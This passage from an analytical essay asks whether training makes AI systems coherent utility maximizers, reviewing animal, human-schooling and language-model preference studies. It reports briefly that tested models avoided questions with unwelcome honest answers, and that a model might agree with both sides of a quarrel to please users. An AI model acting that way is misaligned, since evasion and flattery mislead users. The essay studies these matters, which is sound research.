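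Random errors would not produce this result. If each food had a fixed value to the slime mould, adding a worse food could draw choices away from the others, but it shouldn't make the best one more popular. People show the same effect, as in the decoy experiments with USB drives. According to Discover, animals "from birds to bees" also choose in this comparative way, and Hemingway (2021) lists similar findings in frogs and fish, though the conditions that cause them are still poorly understood.

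A defender of Stanovich could reply that some of these animals only look incoherent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik) traces apparent violations in starlings to how much energy the birds have. If adding a poor feeder to an experiment makes the birds eat less, they will be hungrier when they choose between the other two feeders. A hungry bird and a full one can have different preferences without either being irrational.

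The available options can also carry information. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can still violate transitivity. A food on offer now may indicate what will be available soon, so the animal's best choice between two foods can depend on what it expects to find next. An experimenter who assumes that only the present meal matters will record the animal's choices as inconsistent.

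These explanations make animals look more coherent, but similar ones can do the same for people, as the guest with the cake shows. Zilhão warns against redefining an animal's goals until its choices fit, since this could make any behaviour look coherent. He also rejects Stanovich's assumption that natural selection would make animals consistent if complexity didn't interfere. Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and the choices that help them do so need not follow a simple ranking of foods. He concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more coherent than people.

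That seems too strong, because nobody has given a large range of species the same test. But the slime mould shows that a simple mind doesn't guarantee coherent choices. The evidence also doesn't support a steady rise in coherence from slime moulds to people, since decoys sway both.

Ant colonies are the most interesting exception. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) offered colonies a choice of nests. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies divided about equally between two nests, and adding a worse nest similar to one of them had no effect. With so few colonies, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but they would probably have seen a large one.

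Individual ants are less consistent than colonies, and Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, attribute the consistency to the group. But colonies don't always choose better than single ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies did better when two options were hard to tell apart, but not when the difference was obvious.

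National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* explains that colonies put less effort into comparing their options than a lone ant does, which sometimes leads them to choose wrongly when the choice is easy. This may also protect them from decoys. A decoy makes a similar option look good in comparison, so it should have little influence on a colony whose members make few comparisons. If so, the colony's choices are coherent because of how it divides up the work, and a lone ant can judge easy choices better than a colony even though its choices are less coherent.

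## Training and selection as sources of coherence

Premise 5 is that the way machines become more capable also makes them more coherent. Its plausibility depends on where people's coherence comes from, which a correlation between ability and coherence among adults does not show.

Comparing abler adults with less able ones doesn't show what happens when one person's ability rises, or how much evolution did to make human brains coherent. Similarly, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but a typist who tries to go faster than usual makes more mistakes. Neither fact explains how humans evolved hands that can type.

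Machine training changes one system step by step, as schooling changes a child. But it starts from random numbers, so it also has to do what evolution did for people.

### A year of extra schooling

Schooling provides some of the best evidence about change within people, because researchers can compare similar groups who received different amounts of it. In 2012, researchers in Malawi randomly chose classes of secondary-school girls to receive a year's fees and a cash stipend. Four years later, they gave the girls tasks about risk and about waiting for money, and scored how well each girl's choices fitted a utility function. They report that girls from the chosen classes scored higher (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2018, *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*).

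J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary of the trial, covers 2,812 girls. Those who had been in ninth grade, the first year of secondary school, gained 3.3 percentage points on the risk task and 3.1 on the waiting task. Both gains are slightly larger than the 2.6-point gap between more and less educated people in the Dutch study. Girls who had been in tenth grade gained nothing, but the programme hadn't improved their schooling either.

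The gain is too large to come only from girls whom the programme kept in school. The programme reduced the share of ninth-graders who dropped out by 8.3 percentage points. To account for the whole 3.3-point gain, those girls would have had to gain about 40 points on average, when girls outside the programme already averaged about 83 out of 100. So the programme probably also helped girls who would have stayed anyway, perhaps because they missed fewer lessons or worried less about money. Alternatively, chance may have inflated the result.

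Higher ability seems to explain little of the gain. In an early analysis of the programme, Kim (2014) found that it raised cognitive ability by 0.215 standard deviations. Among the Dutch participants, one standard deviation of ability was associated with a score 2.5 points higher on the index. If the same relationship held in Malawi, the rise in ability would add about half a point, a sixth of the gain on the risk task. J-PAL reports that changes in preferences, cognition and personality together explain only about a third of the effect. Most of the effect therefore has other causes, which might be absent when a machine gains ability.

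A 1972 school reform in England had no such effect. It raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) gave 25 choices about risk to 2,700 people born within 36 months of that date. The reform had affected people's education, qualifications and income, but not the quality of their decisions.

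The two results conflict less than they seem to. Before the reform, nearly 25% of pupils left school at 15, according to IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?*, so the reform gave an extra year to only a minority. If each of them gained 3.3 points, the average would rise by only 0.8. With 1,350 people on each side of the date and scores as spread out as the Dutch ones, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, so the study would miss such an effect more often than not. The English participants also took the test decades after leaving school, so any effect could have faded.

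Coherence may also change without any change in ability or schooling. *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction* reports that people who received one form of electrical brain stimulation had the fewest preference violations when sharing money, though the stimulation presumably didn't make them more intelligent. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* reports that hunger had no significant effect on consistency in a budget task, so never getting hungry may give machines little advantage here.

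### Selection against costly mistakes

Evolution can favour coherence only where incoherence leaves an animal with fewer descendants. Suppose an early human had a preference cycle over three berry patches. She would lose something only if she kept walking from one to the next, and she would usually be full before she had visited all three. If the cycle made her miss one meal in a thousand, but a brain that checked its preferences for consistency needed 1% more food, selection would favour the inconsistent brain.

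Evolution gave people many separate drives, such as hunger, fear and affection for their children. Each drive only has to work well enough in the situations where it usually matters, even if the drives together don't produce a single ranking of options.

Bales makes a similar point about institutions. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can give a board of three directors cyclic preferences, as it does with Carol's three motives. Democracies also reverse their policies when the government changes. Since these institutions survive, either their inconsistency does them little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Bales calls this argument "handwavey", and a board may seldom face three options on which its members disagree in the way that produces a cycle.

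The correlation between ability and coherence among adults is a poor guide to past selection, because a weak correlation is compatible with strong selection for coherence or with none. If selection had made everyone highly coherent, there would be little variation in coherence left for ability to predict.

### How a language model learns to choose

A language model first learns to predict text. It gives a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts the model to make the word the author wrote more likely. The text comes from many authors with different preferences, and the model has to predict what each of them would write.

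Suppose the authors are discussing holidays, and a third of them have each of Carol's three rankings. Each author is coherent, but two thirds of them share each of Carol's circular preferences, such as camping over the hotel. The usual penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives probability *q* to "camping" when the alternative is the hotel, its average penalty is

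−(2/3) ln *q* − (1/3) ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.64, when *q* is 2/3. A model that nearly always chose camping, with *q* at 0.99, would have an average penalty of 1.54. Training therefore rewards the model for reproducing the authors' disagreement. If the model then always gave its most likely answer, its choices would be circular.

The model can predict text better when the earlier text shows who is writing. If a reviewer has already complained twice about prices, they probably prefer camping. So training a model to predict text rewards it for imitating many consistent people, but not for having consistent goals of its own. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) that the training text contains every human attitude to failure, from being crushed by it to barely noticing it.

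In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers often use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. In the standard formula, if two answers score *r* and *s*, the probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + exp(*s* − *r*)).

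A reward model that gives each option a single score can't represent a cycle of preferences. If raters disagreed about the three holidays the way the authors do, the best-fitting reward model would give all three the same score.

A reward model ranks answers to a single request consistently, which is much weaker than ranking outcomes consistently. If a language model recommends camping to one user and a city break to another with the same needs, both answers can score highly for being clear and helpful. As long as the reward model scores each answer separately, the contradiction doesn't lower either score. Preference training therefore rewards a consistent style, such as politeness, more reliably than it rewards consistent answers or goals.

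Preference training may give a model something more like preferences. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an experiment by Berg and Kaiser on the model OLMo-2-32B, which tested whether a hidden signal for "good" or "bad" inside the model affected its choices. The signal had almost no effect after the model was trained to predict text, but it began to affect choices during preference training. This shows that the model's choices came to depend on an internal evaluation, but not that its evaluations were consistent with one another.

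Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the aim as finding the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Such a policy would maximize expected utility, with the reward as its utility.

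This is a good reason to expect coherence from training, but training can fall short of its aim. Rawat warns that the algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that they have done so. The reward also applies only to situations that come up in training. Suppose some tasks reward a model for thorough work and others reward it for saving time, but no task requires it to trade one for the other. Like the museum director, the model could do well at both without a fixed rate of exchange between them.

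Long tasks penalize some kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a model has a 2% chance at each step of switching its approach to a job, which forces it to start again. It will finish a 10-step job without switching 82% of the time, but a 200-step job only about 2% of the time. Jhaveri and colleagues expect longer tasks to reward models that respond to setbacks in a stable way, especially when other AI systems have to plan around those models' actions. They also report that current models' personas drift over long sessions.

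Finishing a long job requires a stable goal only until the job is done. A decorator might paint one client's kitchen white and the next client's black, and a model that does what its users ask similarly has to change goals from one request to the next. Reinforcement learning on such tasks rewards task success, so it rewards consistent goals only as far as each task needs them.

Finally, developers decide which models to keep. Bales describes strong selection pressure under which the most capable systems survive. This too is selection for success, so inconsistency matters only if customers or benchmarks detect it. A model that quotes a builder two prices for the same job will probably lose customers, but one that agrees with both sides of a quarrel in separate conversations may please them both.

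### Training for coherence directly

Developers could also train a model to be coherent without making it more capable. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes doing this with representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which state exactly what patterns of choice fit some utility function. A program would invent choice problems, give them to the model, and penalize it in training based on how far its answers depart from those patterns, so nobody would have to supply the right answers.

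The simplest of these penalties concerns beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. Someone could sell it two tickets at 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it stays dry. The seller takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather, making a profit of 20p. The penalty is this profit divided by the tickets' total face value of £2, which gives 0.1. It falls to zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%.

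For preferences, the penalty is 1 minus the CCEI. The shopper who bought apples and pears inconsistently scored 0.75, so her penalty would be 0.25. A third penalty tests whether choices under uncertainty fit one set of beliefs and one utility function together. Andrews stresses that a model could have no penalty and still have terrible goals.

A system that chooses coherently could also have very little ability. A program a few lines long that always spends half its money on apples and half on pears scores a perfect 1 on the CCEI at any prices. A shopper following the same rule might buy 6 apples and 3 pears one day, then 3 apples and 6 pears the next after prices changed, and she could not afford the other basket on either day.

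Andrews proves mathematical properties of the penalties but doesn't train a model with them. The paper does describe other work in which training made models more coherent. Betz and Richardson made language models' probability judgements more coherent by training the models on their own output. Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only for forecasting correctly, and its forecasts also became harder to exploit.

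The forecasting result supports premise 5, since coherence increased with skill at a task. But it concerns beliefs, which become more coherent as they become more accurate. If a model learns the true chance of rain and the true chance of a dry day, the two will add up to 100% without any special training. Goals have no such facts to match, so better forecasting wouldn't make a model's preferences between holidays consistent.

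In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) instead built coherence into the training data. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases. For each purchase, a program drew a random basket and kept it only if some utility function could still explain all of the shopper's choices, including the new one. They then trained Chronos-2, a small forecasting model from Amazon, on 40,000 of these histories, adjusting about 1–2% of its parameters.

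The model was tested on 154 real people, only 20 of whom had made perfectly consistent choices. Its errors in predicting people's next choice fell by 31%, and its errors over 5 to 15 choices fell by 17–18%. So a little training on coherent behaviour can teach a model a pattern that helps it predict even inconsistent people. But predicting choices is different from making them, so these results don't show that the model's own choices are coherent.

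Aguiar and Kashaev prefer their method to Andrews's partly because the CCEI depends so much on how the experimenter designs the test. A penalty based on the CCEI might therefore make a model better at the test without making it much more coherent elsewhere.

### When an agent corrects its own incoherence

Apart from training, an agent might become more coherent by noticing its inconsistencies and removing them. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives four conditions that are roughly necessary for this to happen without outside help.

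The woman who pays pennies to swap fruit will correct her cyclic preferences only if four conditions hold. First, she must be able to detect the cycle, which may be hard if it is spread across thousands of preferences. Second, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth her attention. Third, the loss must make her want to change. She could instead conclude that paying three pennies to end up with the same apple was a good deal, since she approved of every swap. Fourth, she must be able to change her preferences.

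A language model in ordinary use generally fails the fourth condition because it can't retrain itself. Its developers can retrain it, and AI Impacts notes that similar conditions could apply to them. But they would mainly want the model's preferences to match their own. If the developers are fairly coherent, a model that matched them would be too, though coherence itself might give them no further reason to change it.

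If an agent does correct itself, Grace expects its goals to stay similar but conflict less. For example, an agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a single rate, such as twelve. It is much less likely to decide it wants to ride a dolphin, even though that goal could be just as coherent.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is enough

If the exploitation argument worked, it would make the human data unnecessary. Bales argues that it fails however hard an AI system tries to avoid losses, because nobody has found a money pump that works on every agent that violates the expected-utility conditions.

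Someone can violate continuity without facing a guaranteed loss. Suppose she would pay a penny to remove any risk of losing a leg, however small. This violates continuity because no risk is small enough for her to ignore. A trader could charge her a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, but this isn't a guaranteed loss, because she gets something she wanted in return. An AI system that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad would behave the same way, and Bales sees no reason why a capable system couldn't.

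A capable system might also tolerate some inconsistencies that do make it exploitable. An inconsistency causes harm only if someone exploits it or events happen to turn it into a loss, and a trader would need to know the system's preferences to exploit it. Bales adds that people usually take advantage of one another by other means, such as fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market. Satisfying the coherence conditions does not protect an agent from any of these, and developers might do better to put the same effort into teaching a system about finance.

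Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. If a decision depends on 30 yes-or-no questions about the world, there are over a billion combinations of answers, and the expected-utility formula includes a term for each. A system can save work by grouping similar combinations, but it then overlooks some differences between them.

In Bales's account, an AI system with cyclic preferences can have reasons not to build a coherent successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor coherent, it has to leave out one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, which the original system regards as paying to be worse off.

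Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximization but may not bring them close to it. The push should be strongest in common situations where someone is likely to exploit a mistake.

Such a push could also lead to an agent with incomplete preferences. The graduate who couldn't compare law and music seems exploitable. Suppose a law firm offers her a job with the extra £100. She swaps it for a place at a music college, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swaps that for the same law job without the £100, which leaves her £100 worse off with nothing in return.

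She can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an offer she has already given up. She could still swap the better law offer for music, but would then refuse the worse law offer. Her preferences remain incomplete, because if she had started with music, she might have accepted the law job without the £100. Training that penalized only guaranteed losses would not push her to change any further.

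The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no exploitation argument shows that AI systems have complete preferences. Bales suspects that one succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. In any single series of offers, the graduate acts like someone with a complete ranking. But the ranking that fits her choices depends on where she started, so an observer could predict her next choice only by knowing which offers she had already given up.

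### The pressure on machines and on people

The best case for premise 5 is that developers could put a machine under far more pressure to be coherent than people have ever faced. Participants in the Dutch study made 25 choices and got no feedback on their contradictions. Even without feedback, people in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment became more coherent just by repeating choices. Someone making a choice every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about a year to make a million, whereas developers can run many copies of a model at once and correct it after every batch.

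Developers can also meet Grace's conditions more easily than a person can. Andrews notes that testing every combination of options is impractical with people but easy with language models. Once software finds a contradiction, developers can retrain the model to remove it. They may have good reason to, since Chadwick and colleagues have already built money pumps that work on language models. Copies of a model tend to share its weaknesses, so a trader could use the same pump in many conversations, and taking a penny from each of ten million would make £100,000.

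This case shows that developers could make machines much more coherent than people, but not that they will. A company worried about money pumps could limit what its model may spend or block any trade that returns it to where it started. Either would be cheaper than retraining all the model's preferences. Because the pressure doesn't come from capability, developers could also apply it to a weak model and not to a stronger one. The weaker model might then be the more coherent of the two.

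Intensive training might also produce coherence only within the situations that developers test. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or a shopper, because it is unclear whether answers in different roles should agree. A model trained this way could learn one consistent ranking as a shopper and a different one as an investor. If it then had to manage a household's groceries and savings together, it would not have learned how much of one to give up for the other.

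## Coherence and capability in language models' preferences

Since 2025, several groups have also tested the forecast about machines directly, by offering language models choices and checking how consistent their answers are. More capable models are generally more coherent on the simplest test, which counts preference cycles, but the link with capability is weaker on stricter tests and in some cases disappears.

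### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

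They then drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how often a model's choices among them formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The rate fell steeply as capability rose, to below 1% for the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next in a bell curve, with average μₓ and standard deviation σₓ. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

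Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For example, if a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

These choices had no consequences, because the models did not receive what they chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out their choices. In one test, each model saw two questions, chose one and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything, and nearly every model preferred these. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers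 would be unwelcome.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Scores ranged from 12 for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between these scores and the rate of cycles, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.67, so more capable models tended to choose more coherently. Five other measures of capability gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82.

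However, according to Wang and colleagues, a study by Yamin and others from about the same time found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

Language models also don't need much capability to score well on a simple test. Mazeika and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which earlier models chose rationally in small tasks, such as dividing a budget.

The fall in cycles could also come entirely from fewer random errors. Wang and colleagues seem to have shown each model each pair of questions only once, so they could not tell a random error from a settled preference. Premise 2 requires that capability also reduce other kinds of incoherence.

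### The order and number of options

Some cycles don't depend on what the options are. If a model always picks whichever option comes first and the experimenter randomizes the order, the model will produce as many cycles as one that answers at random.

One model, Llama 3.3 70B, came close to this in a second test. Wang and colleagues offered pairs of tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in sectors such as health care and real estate. The model had to start on the task it chose, and the researchers cut it off after 300 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) without having warned it. When two tasks were equally attractive, Llama was 257 times as likely to choose the first as the second.

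The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would pick one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the Quora questions, this left 14 models and weakened the correlation from −0.67 to −0.60. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant.

On the professional tasks, the link with capability was much weaker. With the biased models removed, the correlation was −0.25, compared with −0.48 to −0.63 for other capability measures across the whole set of models. If there were no true correlation, one at least as strong as −0.25 would still appear 42% of the time (p = 0.42). But only 13 models remained, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.70 to +0.35. The result is too imprecise to count for much against the link.

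Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit the model, but the cause matters when inferring consistent goals from capability. A habit of picking the first option doesn't reflect how a model ranks the options, so losing the habit doesn't show that the ranking has become more consistent. On average, models that reasoned before answering had less than half the position bias of models that didn't on the questions, and about a quarter on the professional tasks.

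A model can also rank options consistently and still be sensitive to how they are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offered 12 models investments described by their expected return and how much the return varied. Each model had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and they always or almost always avoided investments with a lower return and more risk. Their choices also responded smoothly to small changes in return and risk.

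But moving an investment to a different place on the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly it favoured one of the original two over the other. Suppose a model chooses a cautious fund over a risky one by three to one. A bad third fund might attract a few choices, but the ratio between the first two should stay the same. If it falls to two to one, the model still ranks the cautious fund above the risky one. If the original split had been 52 to 48, however, a shift of the same proportion would have reversed the preference.

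Buchanan and Foster find that models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't. Adding a worse third option can change how strongly a model prefers one option to another, but the effect shows only when the model is nearly indifferent between them. People and slime moulds are also sensitive to a worse third option.

This test concerns irrelevant alternatives, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. The investment task described each option only by an average and a spread, so it did not test independence.

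### Gambles, delays and open questions

Dohmen and Gerasimou found no significant link between people's reasoning ability and whether they satisfied independence, but Mazeika and colleagues did find a link between models' capability and how closely their choices fit expected utility. For an expected-utility maximizer, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, equals the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate the utility of gambles and compared it with that average.

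The gap between the two numbers was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities for itself. In one such test, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility of wins by individual candidates. Across these tests, the gap had a correlation of about −0.68 with MMLU scores.

This is better support for the forecast than a low rate of cycles, because it concerns expected utility itself. But less random answers could explain some of the result. If a weak model answers almost at random, the utility it seems to give a gamble will have little to do with the utilities it seems to give the prizes. The gap would then be smaller in models that answer less randomly, even if they were no better at weighing probabilities. The researchers also averaged the gap over many gambles, so a model with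 a small average gap could still show a specific violation, such as the certainty effect.

Choices about waiting support the opposite conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later, and calculated how quickly the models discounted money as the delay grew. Someone who discounts exponentially reduces a sum's value by the same percentage for every month of delay, so the passing of time alone never changes her mind. Someone who discounts hyperbolically applies a larger percentage to the first months than to later ones, as in Ainslie's account of temptation.

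In more capable models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse. Mazeika and colleagues infer that these models give considerable weight to the distant future. The same pattern suggests that larger models may be less consistent over time, but this evidence is indirect because one option was always an immediate $1,000. To observe a preference reversal, a researcher would have to offer two delayed payments, then offer them again when the earlier one was due.

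It is also unclear how closely models follow their fitted utilities outside a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is much better than guessing if there were many paintings to choose from, but the models still named a lower-ranked option more than a third of the time.

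Direct questions can produce a larger mismatch. The forced choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fit a utility function that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, which would contradict that function.

In its stronger form, the forecast is that a capable machine contains an explicit utility function. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while the model processed a description of that outcome, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. These models therefore hold information from which their preferences can be worked out, but they might not use it when they choose.

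### When an outcome improves

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't measure preferences about outcomes that aren't on the list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers reliable buses to a new park should normally also prefer very reliable buses to the park.

The researchers took 100 statements from the list Mazeika and colleagues had used. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing one valued feature at a time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that the seven versions were in the right order. The researchers then had each model compare every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

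This produces a curve of seven win rates for each comparison. If the model is coherent, the buses' win rate against the park should never fall as the buses improve. Ajayi and colleagues call a curve strictly monotonic if none of its six steps goes down. Across 16 model versions (counting a model with reasoning on and off as two), an average of 59.5% of curves met this standard.

The test is harsh because a curve fails if it goes down at any of its six steps. If each step independently had a 92% chance of not going down, only about 61% of curves would pass (0.92^6 ≈ 0.61). Most curves rose overall despite an occasional dip, so the models responded to improvements, but not reliably at every step.

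A model can have almost no cycles on a fixed list and still fail this test in two ways. First, suppose it prefers the park to very reliable buses, very reliable buses to reliable ones, and reliable buses to the park. These preferences form a cycle, but nobody will find it if the list includes only one version of the buses. Also, three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will rarely include two versions of the same thing.

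Second, a curve can fail without any cycle. If the model chooses reliable buses over the park 90% of the time and very reliable buses over the park 85% of the time, the curve goes down, but there is no cycle because the model usually prefers the buses in both cases.

When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. They made mistakes mainly when they compared each version with something else.

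A model can also pass the test by ignoring the improvements. If it chose the buses over the park every time, its curve would be flat at 100% and would pass because it never goes down. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but its average curve was nearly flat and only 58% of its curves showed a statistically clear rise, the lowest share of all. A flat curve can be coherent, since someone who badly wants a park may not care how good the buses are. But a high pass rate doesn't show that a model weighs improvements consistently.

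Ajayi and colleagues found no steady link with capability. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, each with reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning, although the two were at opposite ends of the capability range in Wang and colleagues' study. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training smaller models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

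The effect of reasoning is more informative than the comparisons between sizes, because reasoning changes how a single model answers without changing its training. It is a little like giving a person more time to think. But in all three sizes, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a statistically clear rise, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves. Reasoning also does not always help. It lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

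### One ranking or several

These failures could be noise around a single ranking, or they could come from several rankings within one model. Ajayi and colleagues doubt that noise is the whole explanation, because pass rates varied by topic. Without reasoning, models passed the test on 38% of curves about personal freedom and 68% of those about life and species. The researchers suspect that the training text contains more disagreement about freedom. But only three of the 100 statements concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species, so a few awkwardly written versions could account for the difference.

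Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked directly for several rankings. Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on how often an agent makes each choice. If a model chooses coffee over tea 70% of the time and tea over water 60% of the time, the condition requires it to choose coffee over water at least 70% of the time. In general, if an agent chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

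An agent with one ranking and the same kind of noise on every option always meets this condition. If coffee has a score of 3, tea 2 and water 0, the gap between coffee and water is the sum of the other two gaps. Noise reverses a choice less often when the gap is larger, so the agent must choose coffee over water at least as reliably as it chooses coffee over tea or tea over water.

Carol violates the condition if she follows each of her three motives in turn when choosing a holiday. She picks camping over the hotel two times out of three, and the hotel over the city break just as often. The condition therefore requires her to pick camping over the city break at least two times out of three, but she does so only one time in three.

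Chawla and colleagues gave seven models four tasks with 50 items each. Two were matters of taste or morality, in which models chose the funnier joke or decided which person a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual, in which models chose the larger city or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels, and repeated each comparison.

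For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than could plausibly arise from a single ranking with equal, independent noise in each choice. They remained when the researchers looked only at answers to questions with the same wording and order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but it also sacrificed the old woman to save the athlete.

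Some accounts with a single ranking are still consistent with this. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but A's utility has a standard deviation of 3 while the other two hardly vary. Then B beats C almost every time, while A beats B about 63% of the time and C about 75% of the time. The condition requires A to beat C almost every time, so this agent violates it despite having a single ranking of average utilities. A language model's utilities might also be much noisier for some outcomes than for others.

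Chawla and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which a model has up to five rankings and draws one at random for each comparison. To test it, they hid some pairs of items, fitted the rankings to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. In most cases, several rankings predicted these choices at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

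A model that behaves as if it had several rankings doesn't necessarily have several goals. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about three rankings of American cities by population. Two of them placed Denver third out of 50, and the most common one placed it 41st. There is only one correct order, so the model's factual mistakes varied from one answer to the next. Some moral choices could also vary without reflecting several goals, if a model is unsure what a question means.

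Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons together could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they infer. They estimated the equivalent of 2.6 rankings for people on the moral dilemmas, but they pooled many people's answers, so this doesn't mean that a typical person has more than one.

The study has too few models to establish a trend with capability, but it includes an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one from each of two families. From Google's Gemma 3 12B to Gemma 4 31B, the estimated number of rankings fell from 1.9 to 1 on the moral dilemmas, rose from 1 to 3.1 on the jokes, and stayed at 1 on both factual tasks. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, the number fell on three tasks and hardly changed on the moral dilemmas, though one model's estimate for the dilemmas and the other's for half-lives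 are unreliable. Newer and larger models may therefore tend towards a single ranking, but the results on jokes show that they don't on every subject.

### Correlations across models and across people

Models' capability has a correlation of −0.67 with their rate of cycles, and people's ability has a correlation of about 0.2 with their coherence. The sizes of these correlations can't be compared, because they describe different populations and come from different kinds of test. The signs differ only because one study counts incoherent choices and the other scores coherent ones.

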